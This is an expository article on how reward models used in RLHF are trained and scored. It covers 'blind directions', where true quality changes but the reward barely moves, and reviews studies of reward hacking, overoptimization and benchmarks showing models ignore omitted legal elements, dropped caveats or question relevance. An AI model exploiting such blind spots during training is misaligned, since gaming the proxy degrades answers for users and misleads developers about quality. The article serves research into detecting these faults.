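# Blind directions in reward models and how policy optimization exploits them

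## Reward models and the policies trained on them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use it as a stand-in for human judgment when they train a language model such as a chatbot, because training needs scores for far more responses than people could read. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model can have blind directions, which are ways a response can change that matter to the person who asked but barely affect the score. A language model trained toward high scores can get worse along a blind direction while its reward keeps rising.

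*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they sample responses from the fine-tuned language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. During this last step, the language model is called the policy and written π(y|x), which is the probability of response y given prompt x. A frozen copy from the start of the step serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

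RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. They use reward models mostly when no such check is available, for style and for what Lambert describes as subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response the rater chose. Raters compare responses because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a perfect one or grade an answer on an absolute scale. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political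 positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, but the two differ in accuracy, length and caution, and the label does not record which of these differences led to the choice. In a common variant, another language model chooses between the responses. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward model then takes on that judge's biases as well.

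To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the dataset.

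Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a rater picks the Ramaphosa answer is σ(1.5), about 0.82. The rater did pick it, so the loss on this pair is −log 0.82, about 0.20. If the rater had picked the Zuma answer, the loss would have been 1.70. The next update widens the gap a little. Its gradient is proportional to 0.18, the probability the model assigned to the Zuma answer, so pairs that the model already predicts correctly with high confidence contribute almost nothing to training.

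Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap at 1.5 and changes nothing that depends on it. The loss therefore fixes scores only up to a constant, which can differ from one prompt to the next. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy under the training objective described below. The arbitrary constant is therefore harmless for training, but a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is no reason to think the first response is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behavior of the policies it produces, not by its raw scores.

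### The linear reward head

In the usual design the reward model starts life as a language model. Developers take a transformer, the standard network architecture for text, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put a single linear layer in its place. The transformer reads the prompt and response and computes a vector h, the hidden state, often the one at the last position of the text. The new layer, the reward head, maps that vector to a number:

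r = w·h + b.

Here w is a vector of learned weights with the same length as h, and b is a constant. According to Liu and colleagues, that length is 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter one. For two responses to the same prompt, b cancels and the score gap is w·(h_A − h_B). If the transformer is held fixed, fitting the reward head is therefore ordinary logistic regression, with the difference between the two hidden states as the input and the rater's choice as the outcome. Developers usually train the transformer and the head together, so h changes as well as w. In both cases, the score depends on h only through one weighted sum of its entries.

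This setup differs from the one Bradley and Terry wrote for. A chess rating is estimated from many games by the same player, but in preference data each response is a new piece of text, so the network has to infer its score from features it shares with other responses. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, call this Bradley-Terry regression, as opposed to the classical estimation of one score per competitor. It allows a reward model to score text that no rater has seen, but those scores are extrapolations.

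Other kinds of scorer are in use:

- A pairwise preference classifier, such as the one in *GRAM* (2025), reads both responses at once and predicts a label for the better one.
- A language model used as a judge follows written instructions to compare or grade responses, often after writing out its reasons.
- A multi-objective head, a variant that *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) covers, produces separate scores for several qualities, which developers then combine.

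### What the policy maximizes

Maximizing the expected reward alone would let the policy go anywhere the reward model happens to give high scores. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The standard objective, averaged over prompts, is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with y drawn from the policy π. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average over the policy's own responses of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two distributions coincide, and it grows as the policy puts probability on responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the price of that movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

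The objective has an exact solution:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is thus the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). Take the two answers about South Africa again, with scores 2.0 and 0.5, and suppose that the reference policy gives them equal probability. At β = 1 the optimal policy favors the first by e^1.5, about 4.5 to 1. At β = 0.1 it favors it by e^15, more than three million to 1. Two responses with equal scores keep exactly the odds they had under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. A constant added to every score on a prompt changes Z(x) and nothing else, which is why the freedom in the Bradley-Terry scores does no damage here.

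Developers don't compute this solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Instead, they approximate it with policy-gradient methods, the best known of which is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and a small update to the policy's parameters makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. This process repeats with new responses from the updated policy. Direct Preference Optimization, an alternative introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy's own log-probabilities, then trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

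### Best-of-N

Best-of-N selection is the simplest optimizer and changes no parameters. It samples N responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters, so a reward model that ranked every response correctly would still select the best one even if the gaps between its scores were all wrong. The reweighted policy above, by contrast, depends on the size of those gaps.

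*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally likely responses, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Best-of-N returns the worse response only when all N samples are that response, which happens with probability 1/2^N, or about one time in a thousand at N = 10. The paper also proves that, in general, the KL divergence of the best-of-N policy from the reference policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a formula that earlier work had treated as an equality. With natural logarithms, the bound is about 1.8 at N = 16 and 5.2 at N = 512, so best-of-N stays fairly close to the reference policy in KL even when N is large.

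Using a reward model to pick the best of N responses can reduce accuracy when N is large. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and let a reward model choose among them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with N to a peak of 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. The policy was not trained, so the whole decline comes from selection. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to atypical responses, on which the reward model is unreliable. A larger pool contains more of these responses, and taking the maximum picks out the ones whose scores are too high.

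### Reward hacking

This is a case of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor results as measured by true value, meaning what designers or users want from a response. Here the proxy is the reward model's score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way around. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen. So a proxy can omit something valuable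 without being hackable, but in this example that depends on the short list of things the robot can do. Once the paper allows every policy that chooses its actions at random with some probability, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant.

Their definition concerns what could happen under some change of policy, whereas overoptimization is the stage of an actual run when the reward still rises but the true value falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it for selection methods by a threshold in optimization strength. Beyond that threshold, the expected true reward is lower than at the threshold, although the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep growing. Gao and colleagues charted this pattern for learned reward models in 2023.

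### Why accuracy on stored pairs is not enough

Developers normally choose a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs in a fixed test set for which it scores the preferred response higher. But accuracy is only weakly linked to how good a policy the reward model trains. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models and measured how much true reward each run gained, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. The rank correlation between accuracy and gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. It also stayed below 0.4 for refined versions of accuracy that discount errors unlikely to do harm. ArmoRM is itself a learned scorer with its own faults, but the pattern was similar when a GPT model judged the results instead.

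Part of the problem is which responses the test contains. The test set, or audit distribution, is a fixed collection of response pairs, often written by other models. During policy training, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, warn that accuracy on the test pairs can mislead when they differ substantially from the policy's responses. Optimization tends to make them differ, since its purpose is to change what the policy writes.

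Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses a policy is likely to produce, training will be slow even when every ranking is correct. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes that minimum ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one whose scores vary more.

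Some reward model errors do more harm than others. In the simplified setting that Shang and colleagues analyze, a wrong score usually does little harm if it is below the policy's average reward, because training moves probability away from that response. A score that is too high on a bad response can draw the policy toward it. Errors on responses that the initial policy almost never writes also do little harm, but the longer training runs, the rarer those responses must have been at the start, and this requirement tightens exponentially with training time.

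Finally, a scorer can rank a stored pair correctly for a bad reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two language models as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies on the RewardBench2 benchmark were 87.9% and 88.5%. They trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each judge, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but the average on those tests collapsed for the policy trained against RRM-32B, the slightly more accurate judge.

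Because these judges write out their reasons, Lai and colleagues could look for a cause. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly picks the kinder of two replies but gives its bulleted list as the reason. This doesn't reduce the judge's accuracy on stored pairs where kind replies also have lists, but a policy in training can supply the list and leave out the kindness. Among RRM-32B's correct verdicts on RewardBench2, 36.7% came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. These percentages are uncertain because one model, Gemini-3-Pro, both wrote the reference explanations and judged the match, and because a judge's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. The policy's collapse appears on the separate tests, so the evidence for it does not depend on these percentages.

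## What it means for a reward model to be blind to a feature

If a linear reward head has weight vector w, a change Δh in the hidden state changes the score by w·Δh, which is zero whenever Δh is orthogonal to w. For a 4,096-dimensional hidden state, the changes that leave the score the same form a 4,095-dimensional subspace. Training can alter which changes fall into this subspace, but it can't make the subspace smaller because the head has only one output.

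Designers want most of this insensitivity, which is a fault only where true value varies. If two answers to a tax question differ only in whether they use "begin" or "start", or in the order of two unrelated points, a good reward model gives both the same score. Some designs deliberately add insensitivity. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the representation in two and connects the reward head only to the part meant to predict human preference. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, a judge can safely treat two situations as one if every answer deserves the same verdict in both.

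Suppose an edit changes a response y to a prompt x into y′. Let Δr = r(x, y′) − r(x, y) be the change in reward, and let ΔV be the change in true value. The reward model is blind to the edit at this response if |ΔV| is large enough for people to care about but |Δr| is below a small tolerance ε. A blind direction is a kind of edit, such as correcting an arithmetic error, for which this holds across many responses.

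The tolerance needs a scale, because scores have no natural unit. One option is the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt. Another, in policy training, is the KL coefficient β. A reward gap of 0.05 between two responses is negligible at β = 1, but at β = 0.01 it multiplies the optimal policy's odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by about 148.

### Correctness and polish

Suppose responses to a prompt differ only in correctness c and polish p. Users care twice as much about correctness as about polish, so the true value of a response is V = 2c + p. The reward model scores r = p.

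If we plot each response with correctness (c) on the horizontal axis and polish (p) on the vertical axis, responses with equal reward lie on horizontal lines. Along one such line, from fluent nonsense to an equally fluent, fully correct answer, true value rises by 2 for every unit of correctness. Responses of equal true value lie on lines that slope down to the right, dropping two units of polish for each unit of correctness gained. An answer with c = 0 and p = 3 has a reward of 3 and a true value of 3, while one with c = 2 and p = 1 has a reward of 1 and a true value of 5.

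This reward model gives correctness zero weight, but its accuracy on stored pairs depends on how strongly the two features are correlated. If c and p are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the model ranks about 65% of random pairs correctly. If their correlation is 0.8, because writers who get things right also tend to write well, it ranks about 86% correctly.

### One response, the average, and other features held fixed

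"Insensitive to correctness" could mean that the score doesn't change with correctness at a particular response, on average, or when everything else stays the same. A reward model can be insensitive in one of these senses but not in another.

If a scorer deducts one point for the first factual error in an answer and nothing for later ones, it is sensitive to an error added to a clean answer but blind to one added to an answer that already has an error. On a test set with equal numbers of both, the average drop is half a point, even though each individual drop is either one point or zero. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. GPT-4o was used to insert false assumptions into mathematical reasoning. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward fell by 1.0 for some of the corrupted solutions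 and barely changed for many others.

A feature can also have an average effect of zero on the score without the reward model being blind to it. If adding a caveat raises the score by 1 on medical prompts and lowers it by 1 on trivia prompts, the effects can average to zero even though the caveat changes the score on every prompt.

Holding other features fixed matters because features are correlated. In the polish example with a correlation of 0.8, responses that are one unit more correct are on average 0.8 units more polished, so they earn 0.8 more reward. Sorting the stored responses by correctness would therefore suggest that the reward model tracks correctness, but the reward gap disappears among responses of equal polish. The same comparison can also hide a feature that the scorer does reward. If the scorer is r = c − L, where L is length, and answers run one unit longer for each unit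 of correctness, the comparison shows no effect of correctness, although the scorer gives it full weight.

For policy training, the comparison that holds other features fixed matters most, because a policy can change polish without changing correctness. A reward model is therefore best described as blind to correctness if, for most of the responses tested, its score hardly changes when an edit changes correctness and as little else as possible. No edit can hold everything else in a text constant, and repairing a wrong derivation, for example, usually changes its length.

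### False sensitivity and noise

False sensitivity is the opposite fault, in which a change moves the reward without moving true value in the same direction. The reward model in the example would have this fault if it also added a point for every bullet and bullets were worth nothing to users.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, show it with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because there are singles and doubles titles. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8. To measure the two faults separately, they use two quantities:

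- Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal responses scores higher by more than a tolerance.
- Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within the tolerance of each other.

On this prompt, with a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25%.

Perfect ranking doesn't rule out false sensitivity. Viswanathan and colleagues analyze a case where true quality is a whole number and the score is that quality plus a bias distributed uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. The scorer never ranks a worse response above a better one, but 81% of the time it gives two equally good responses scores that differ by more than 0.1.

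A scorer that gives every response the same number is the extreme case of blindness, with perfect specificity and no discriminative ability. In the polish example, the reward for polish is correct, since one more unit of polish adds 1 to both r and V. But an edit that gives up one unit of correctness for one unit of polish raises the reward by 1 and lowers true value by 1. Blindness to one feature therefore produces false sensitivity to trades between features, and the fault an audit finds depends on which edits it tests.

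Plain noise is an error unrelated to any feature. It cancels when averaged over many responses, so the mean Δr for an edit approaches the right value. With blindness the mean stays near zero, and with false sensitivity it settles on a wrong value. However, a trained reward model is normally a fixed function of the text, so an error that looks random on a few examples can still follow a pattern that a policy can learn. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), for example, trained reward models on preference data with some of the labels swapped at random. At a 50% swap rate the labels contain no information about preference, but the scores still tended to follow length, with a correlation of 0.39, up from 0.16 with clean labels.

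### What image classifiers showed

Research on image classifiers distinguishes the same two faults. The more familiar is excessive sensitivity, where a tiny change to the pixels flips the label. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) studies the other, excessive invariance, where the content of an image changes but the network's output doesn't.

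Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier whose layers can all run backward, so that each vector of final activations corresponds to exactly one image. For ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, 1,000 entries of that vector are the class scores, and the classifier discards the rest. They combined the class scores of one image with the discarded entries of another and ran the network backward. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. To check that this wasn't specific to invertible networks, they searched for such images on an ordinary network, ResNet-152, and it failed in the same way.

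The discarded entries still contained information about the class. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a new classifier trained only on those entries outperformed the original.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which gives a network no incentive to use all the evidence once part of it is enough. They tested this by adding to each digit image a single pixel whose position identified the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training images, but it misclassified 73.8% of test images that lacked the pixel, even though the digits were just as legible.

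This explanation applies to text reward models better than the experiments do. The Bradley-Terry loss is a cross-entropy loss with two outcomes, so if polish is enough to predict the preferred response in most pairs, training does little to teach the model correctness. A feature may also not vary in the preference data at all, which is a different problem from raters' choices not depending on it. The attack that runs the network backward has no direct counterpart, because text is discrete and reward models aren't built from invertible layers.

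Making a model less sensitive to changes that don't matter can make it blinder to changes that do. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined MNIST classifiers with defenses that keep the label constant under any pixel change up to a set size. They made small changes that turned one digit into another for human readers, and asked 40 people to label the results. On images where altering a few pixels had changed the digit people read, an undefended classifier agreed with the human labels 80% of the time, while five defended ones agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. Another defended classifier was proven to be at least 87% accurate under changes up to a given size, but on 50 handmade images within that size, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

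The proof correctly guarantees that the classifier's label stays constant within a certain pixel distance, but people's labels can change within that distance. Training on small rotations and shifts, which don't change the correct label, helped, but classifiers trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended one.

Training a reward model to ignore edits just because they are small would be similarly risky, since changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg adds only one character. The result is not a reason to avoid training a reward model to ignore bullet points, which can be added or removed without changing the content. The MNIST percentages also don't indicate how large the trade-off would be for text.

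A linear head shows why the two faults need separate treatment. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out that a linear map's sensitivity depends on its largest singular value (the most it can stretch any input), while its invariance depends on its smallest singular value and on the inputs it maps to zero. In general, a matrix's sensitivity and invariance are independent. In a reward head, shrinking the weight vector w reduces every response to irrelevant features but does not change which directions the head ignores.

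The same paper describes a classifier that separates two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions while ignoring 10 of them. It scores nearly 100% on ordinary test points. Yet moving any point on the inner sphere to the outer one along the ignored dimensions leaves the output unchanged.

The same text scorer can be too insensitive to some changes and too sensitive to others. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) describes automatic essay graders whose scores hardly change when 20% of an essay's words are altered, but change a lot when someone adds certain trigger words.

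### Features the hidden state lacks and features the head does not read

A reward model can end up scoring r = p in two ways. The hidden state may contain both features, h = (p, c), while the head's weights, w = (1, 0), give correctness zero weight. A new head on the same transformer could then use correctness. Alternatively, the transformer may compute nothing from which a head could recover correctness, so the transformer itself has to change.

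"Never encoded" can't be taken literally, though. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a standard decoder-only transformer, randomly initialized and trained by gradient descent, almost surely gives every input a different final hidden state. Billions of comparisons on six language models also found no two inputs with the same state. A wrong date therefore leaves some trace in h, and the useful question is whether a simple readout can use that trace on new responses.

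Some features aren't in the text being judged. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the right verdict on an answer depends on whether a source passage gives a price range or doesn't mention cost. A judge without the passage has to return the same verdict in both cases, however capable it is. Factual correctness can raise a similar problem. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes correctness as a relation between a model's output and the world that the model need not represent. In its experiments, hidden states predicted whether an answer was correct at most about 3 percentage points better than the best prediction from the prompt alone, a difference within the noise.

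Evidence that a model can encode a feature without using it comes from language models used as judges. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on pairs where the better-looking answer is the worse one. The judges' verdicts matched human labels 45.6% of the time, while probes, which are small classifiers trained on the judges' hidden states, reached 84.6%. Length could explain much of that gap, because always choosing the shorter answer matches the labels 79.9% of the time. With length and other surface features removed, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels.

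Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found a larger contrast for the fluency of news summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with experts and 0 is chance, agreement was −0.42 for Gemma 3's scores and 0.58 for a probe on its hidden state. The negative value means that the scores agreed with the experts less than chance would, so this judge was not blind to fluency in the strict sense. The rubric may be partly responsible, because it asked for text without formatting problems and all the summaries were in lowercase.

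A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that succeeds. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment with 72 cases. In 5 of them, an internal vector steered a model's output even though three decoding methods had all failed to recover the answer.

### Hard cases

Whether insensitivity to length counts as blindness depends on the prompt. Tiwari and colleagues found that rephrasing a solution or changing its wordiness moved the scores of two process reward models by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. Designers want this when a model scores mathematical reasoning, but the same insensitivity to length is blindness if the user has asked for an answer in under 100 words.

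Whether a reward model is blind to a feature depends on how the true value is specified, and for tone, that means deciding whose judgment counts. After a failed presentation, one user wants sympathy and another finds it patronizing. If the score doesn't respond to warmth, the reward model is blind to something the first user values and fails to penalize something the second user dislikes. If the true value is an average over users, the two effects may cancel, leaving no fault in ignoring warmth.

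A subtle factual error is a clearer case, because changing a few characters lowers the response's true value and should lower its score too. But an answer can also become wrong without being edited. "Jacob Zuma" was a correct answer to the question about South Africa's president until February 2018 and a wrong one afterward. A fixed reward model gives this identical text the same score before and after that date. The model lacks information about the world, and comparing an original response with an edited one won't detect that.

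Some reward models prefer responses that lack appropriate caveats, which is different from being blind to caveats. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) pairs a good response with a flawed copy of about the same length. In one category, covering fields such as law and compliance, the copy lacks appropriate caveats. A blind reward model would give the two responses nearly equal scores and choose the good one about half the time. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B chose the good one 21.43% of the time, which is a consistent preference for the version without caveats and therefore false sensitivity. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-8B chose it 40% of the time, which is harder to interpret without the size of the score gaps because it could come from near-ties or from large errors in both directions. The difference matters in training because a reversed preference pushes the policy to remove caveats from its responses.

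Blindness has to be checked prompt by prompt, because a feature can be good on one prompt and bad on another. Suppose that a bulleted list adds 1 to the true value of a phone comparison and subtracts 1 from that of a condolence letter, and that the reward model ignores lists. Over equal numbers of both prompts, the average effect of a list is zero on both reward and true value. An audit of averages alone would show perfect agreement, even though the reward model is blind to lists on every prompt.

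In a more extreme test, Tiwari and colleagues paired solutions with unrelated questions. The reward from Skywork's process reward model typically fell by about 0.8. The Qwen model's scores mostly stayed high, even though it had heavily penalized some of the false assumptions in the other test.

### Is a direction only a local notion?

A transformer is nonlinear, so the same kind of edit can move the hidden state differently in different responses. One could object that a "direction" then exists only very close to a single response.

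The head is blind to the same set of changes at every starting point, because the condition w·Δh = 0 doesn't depend on h. Blindness to a feature of the text, however, can depend on the response. Correcting a date in two different answers gives two different values of Δh, and w·Δh may be small for one but not the other. A zero derivative doesn't establish blindness either. The scorer r = p + c², where c is correctness, has zero slope in c at c = 0, yet raising c from 0 to 1 adds a full point. This is why the definition uses whole edits and a stated set of responses. A claim that a reward model is blind to date errors generalizes from the responses someone tested, and it can fail on others.

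Experiments that add vectors to hidden activations provide only limited evidence that a feature has the same direction everywhere. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, estimated directions for six concepts, including hedging and verbosity, from pairs of contrasting texts. In a Skywork reward model, their cosines with w ranged from 0.245 to 0.340. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the score is far from blind to these vectors. Adding more of a concept vector raised the reward nearly linearly, with a slope between 2.8 and 3 times the cosine for all six concepts. A linear head would produce roughly this pattern automatically if the vector were added near the end of the network. The result therefore doesn't establish that adding a hedge to an actual response moves h along the hedging vector.

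ArmoRM's head has no single fixed direction. It has 19 linear outputs, one per objective, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. The combination is a single vector for any one prompt, but it can change between prompts, so the same Δh can leave the score unchanged in one conversation and change it in another. Within the 4,096-dimensional hidden space, a subspace of at least 4,077 dimensions affects none of the 19 outputs.

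## Evidence that trained reward models ignore things people care about

The most direct behavioral evidence comes from matched pairs, meaning two answers to the same prompt that differ in one feature people care about. Researchers score both answers and report the accuracy, which can't establish blindness by itself because it ignores the size of the score gaps. Suppose that ordinary answers to the same prompt differ by several points of reward. The results then read as follows:

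| Accuracy | Score gaps | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 50% | A few hundredths of a point | Blindness to the feature |
| Near 50% | Several points, in both directions | Noise, or a reaction to something else that differs between the answers |
| Well below 50% | Several points | Reversed preference |
| Well below 50% | A few hundredths of a point | Blindness with a slight lean the wrong way |

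If the score gaps between preferred and rejected responses are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, accuracy equals Φ(μ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Dividing every gap by 100 leaves that ratio unchanged, so a model with typical gaps of 3 points can have the same accuracy as one with gaps of 0.03. Accuracy measured on a small test set is also uncertain. On 70 pairs, a scorer that guesses at random will get between 38% and 62% of them right about 95% of the time.

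### RewardHackBench

RewardHackBench, which Liu and colleagues released with the *HARVE* paper in June 2026, has 1,203 pairs of answers covering 13 kinds of flaw. 784 of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw, and three law students reviewed the results. In these pairs, the flawed answers are on average 1.01 times as long as the good ones, so a preference for length can't explain much. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an older test of instruction following, and have no reported length ratios.

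Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on 967 held-out pairs. Average accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, but accuracy varied widely between flaws. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the models and the range across all eight.

| Flaw in the worse answer | GRM 3B | RM-Mistral 7B | FsfairX 8B | Skywork 8B | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
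| Cites invented court cases | 43.5 | 90.3 | 83.9 | 85.5 | 33.9–98.4 |
| Omits part of a legal test | 67.1 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 68.6 | 45.7–78.6 |
| Reverses the burden of proof | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.1–100 |
| Drops appropriate caveats | 21.4 | 57.1 | 40.0 | 62.9 | 21.4–77.1 |
| Answers a neighboring question | 85.8 | 44.8 | 50.7 | 90.3 | 44.8–90.3 |
| Follows an altered instruction | 93.5 | 51.1 | 57.6 | 95.7 | 43.5–95.7 |
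| Has naturally occurring flaws | 88.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 88.0–95.0 |

GRM's reversal on caveats is the clearest, since it chose correctly on only 15 of 70 pairs, far fewer than guessing would explain. It also scored the answer without caveats higher on all 20 of the extra pairs that Liu and colleagues had set aside to develop their method of editing the reward head. FsfairX's 40% on caveats is within the range of guessing, but FsfairX also scored the worse answer higher on 18 of those 20 extra pairs, so a reversal is more likely than blindness. The only other result too low to explain easily by guessing is from the smallest Skywork model, which scored the answer without invented cases higher on only 21 of 62 pairs.

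RM-Mistral and FsfairX are near chance on both kinds of off-topic answer, which fits blindness to relevance but doesn't prove it. An answer to a different question differs from the good answer in nearly every sentence, so the score gaps are probably not small. More likely, relevance has little effect on these two models' scores, and other differences between the answers determine which one scores higher.

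The best evidence of blindness in RM-Mistral and FsfairX comes from answers that omit part of a legal test. The good and flawed answers are closely matched, and accuracy is near chance. Liu and colleagues report the cosine between the reward head and the average change in hidden state from good to flawed answer, but not the score gaps. For this flaw the cosine is 0.021 in RM-Mistral and 0.020 in FsfairX, close to the 0.016 typical of a random direction. For GRM on caveats it is 0.334. However, a small average can hide opposite effects on different pairs, and a cosine doesn't give the size of a score gap in points.

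Every model did much better when the flawed answer contradicted the law than when it left something out. Six of the eight scored 100% when the flawed answer reversed the burden of proof, but none scored above 79% when it was missing elements. This may be because a false statement appears in the text, whereas noticing an omission requires knowing what a complete answer contains.

Liu and colleagues count ties as failures, so a reward model that gave both answers the same score on every pair would get 0% accuracy. Accuracy alone would not distinguish this blind model from one that always preferred the wrong answer.

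### Deleting or swapping the prompt

Keeping the answer and changing the question tests more directly whether a reward model checks relevance. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did this with reward models for mathematics. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model selected one. It was given the solutions with the right question, with no question, or with a question from another problem. The table shows the average percentage of correct selections on four sets of problems, with the accuracy of a single answer taken without selection for comparison.

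| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B outcome model, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B process model, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Deleting the question has little effect on how reward models score worked solutions. Xu and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect whether a solution is consistent, and depend little on whether it fits the problem. But a worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and states what it is solving for, so a reward model may be able to infer most of the missing question.

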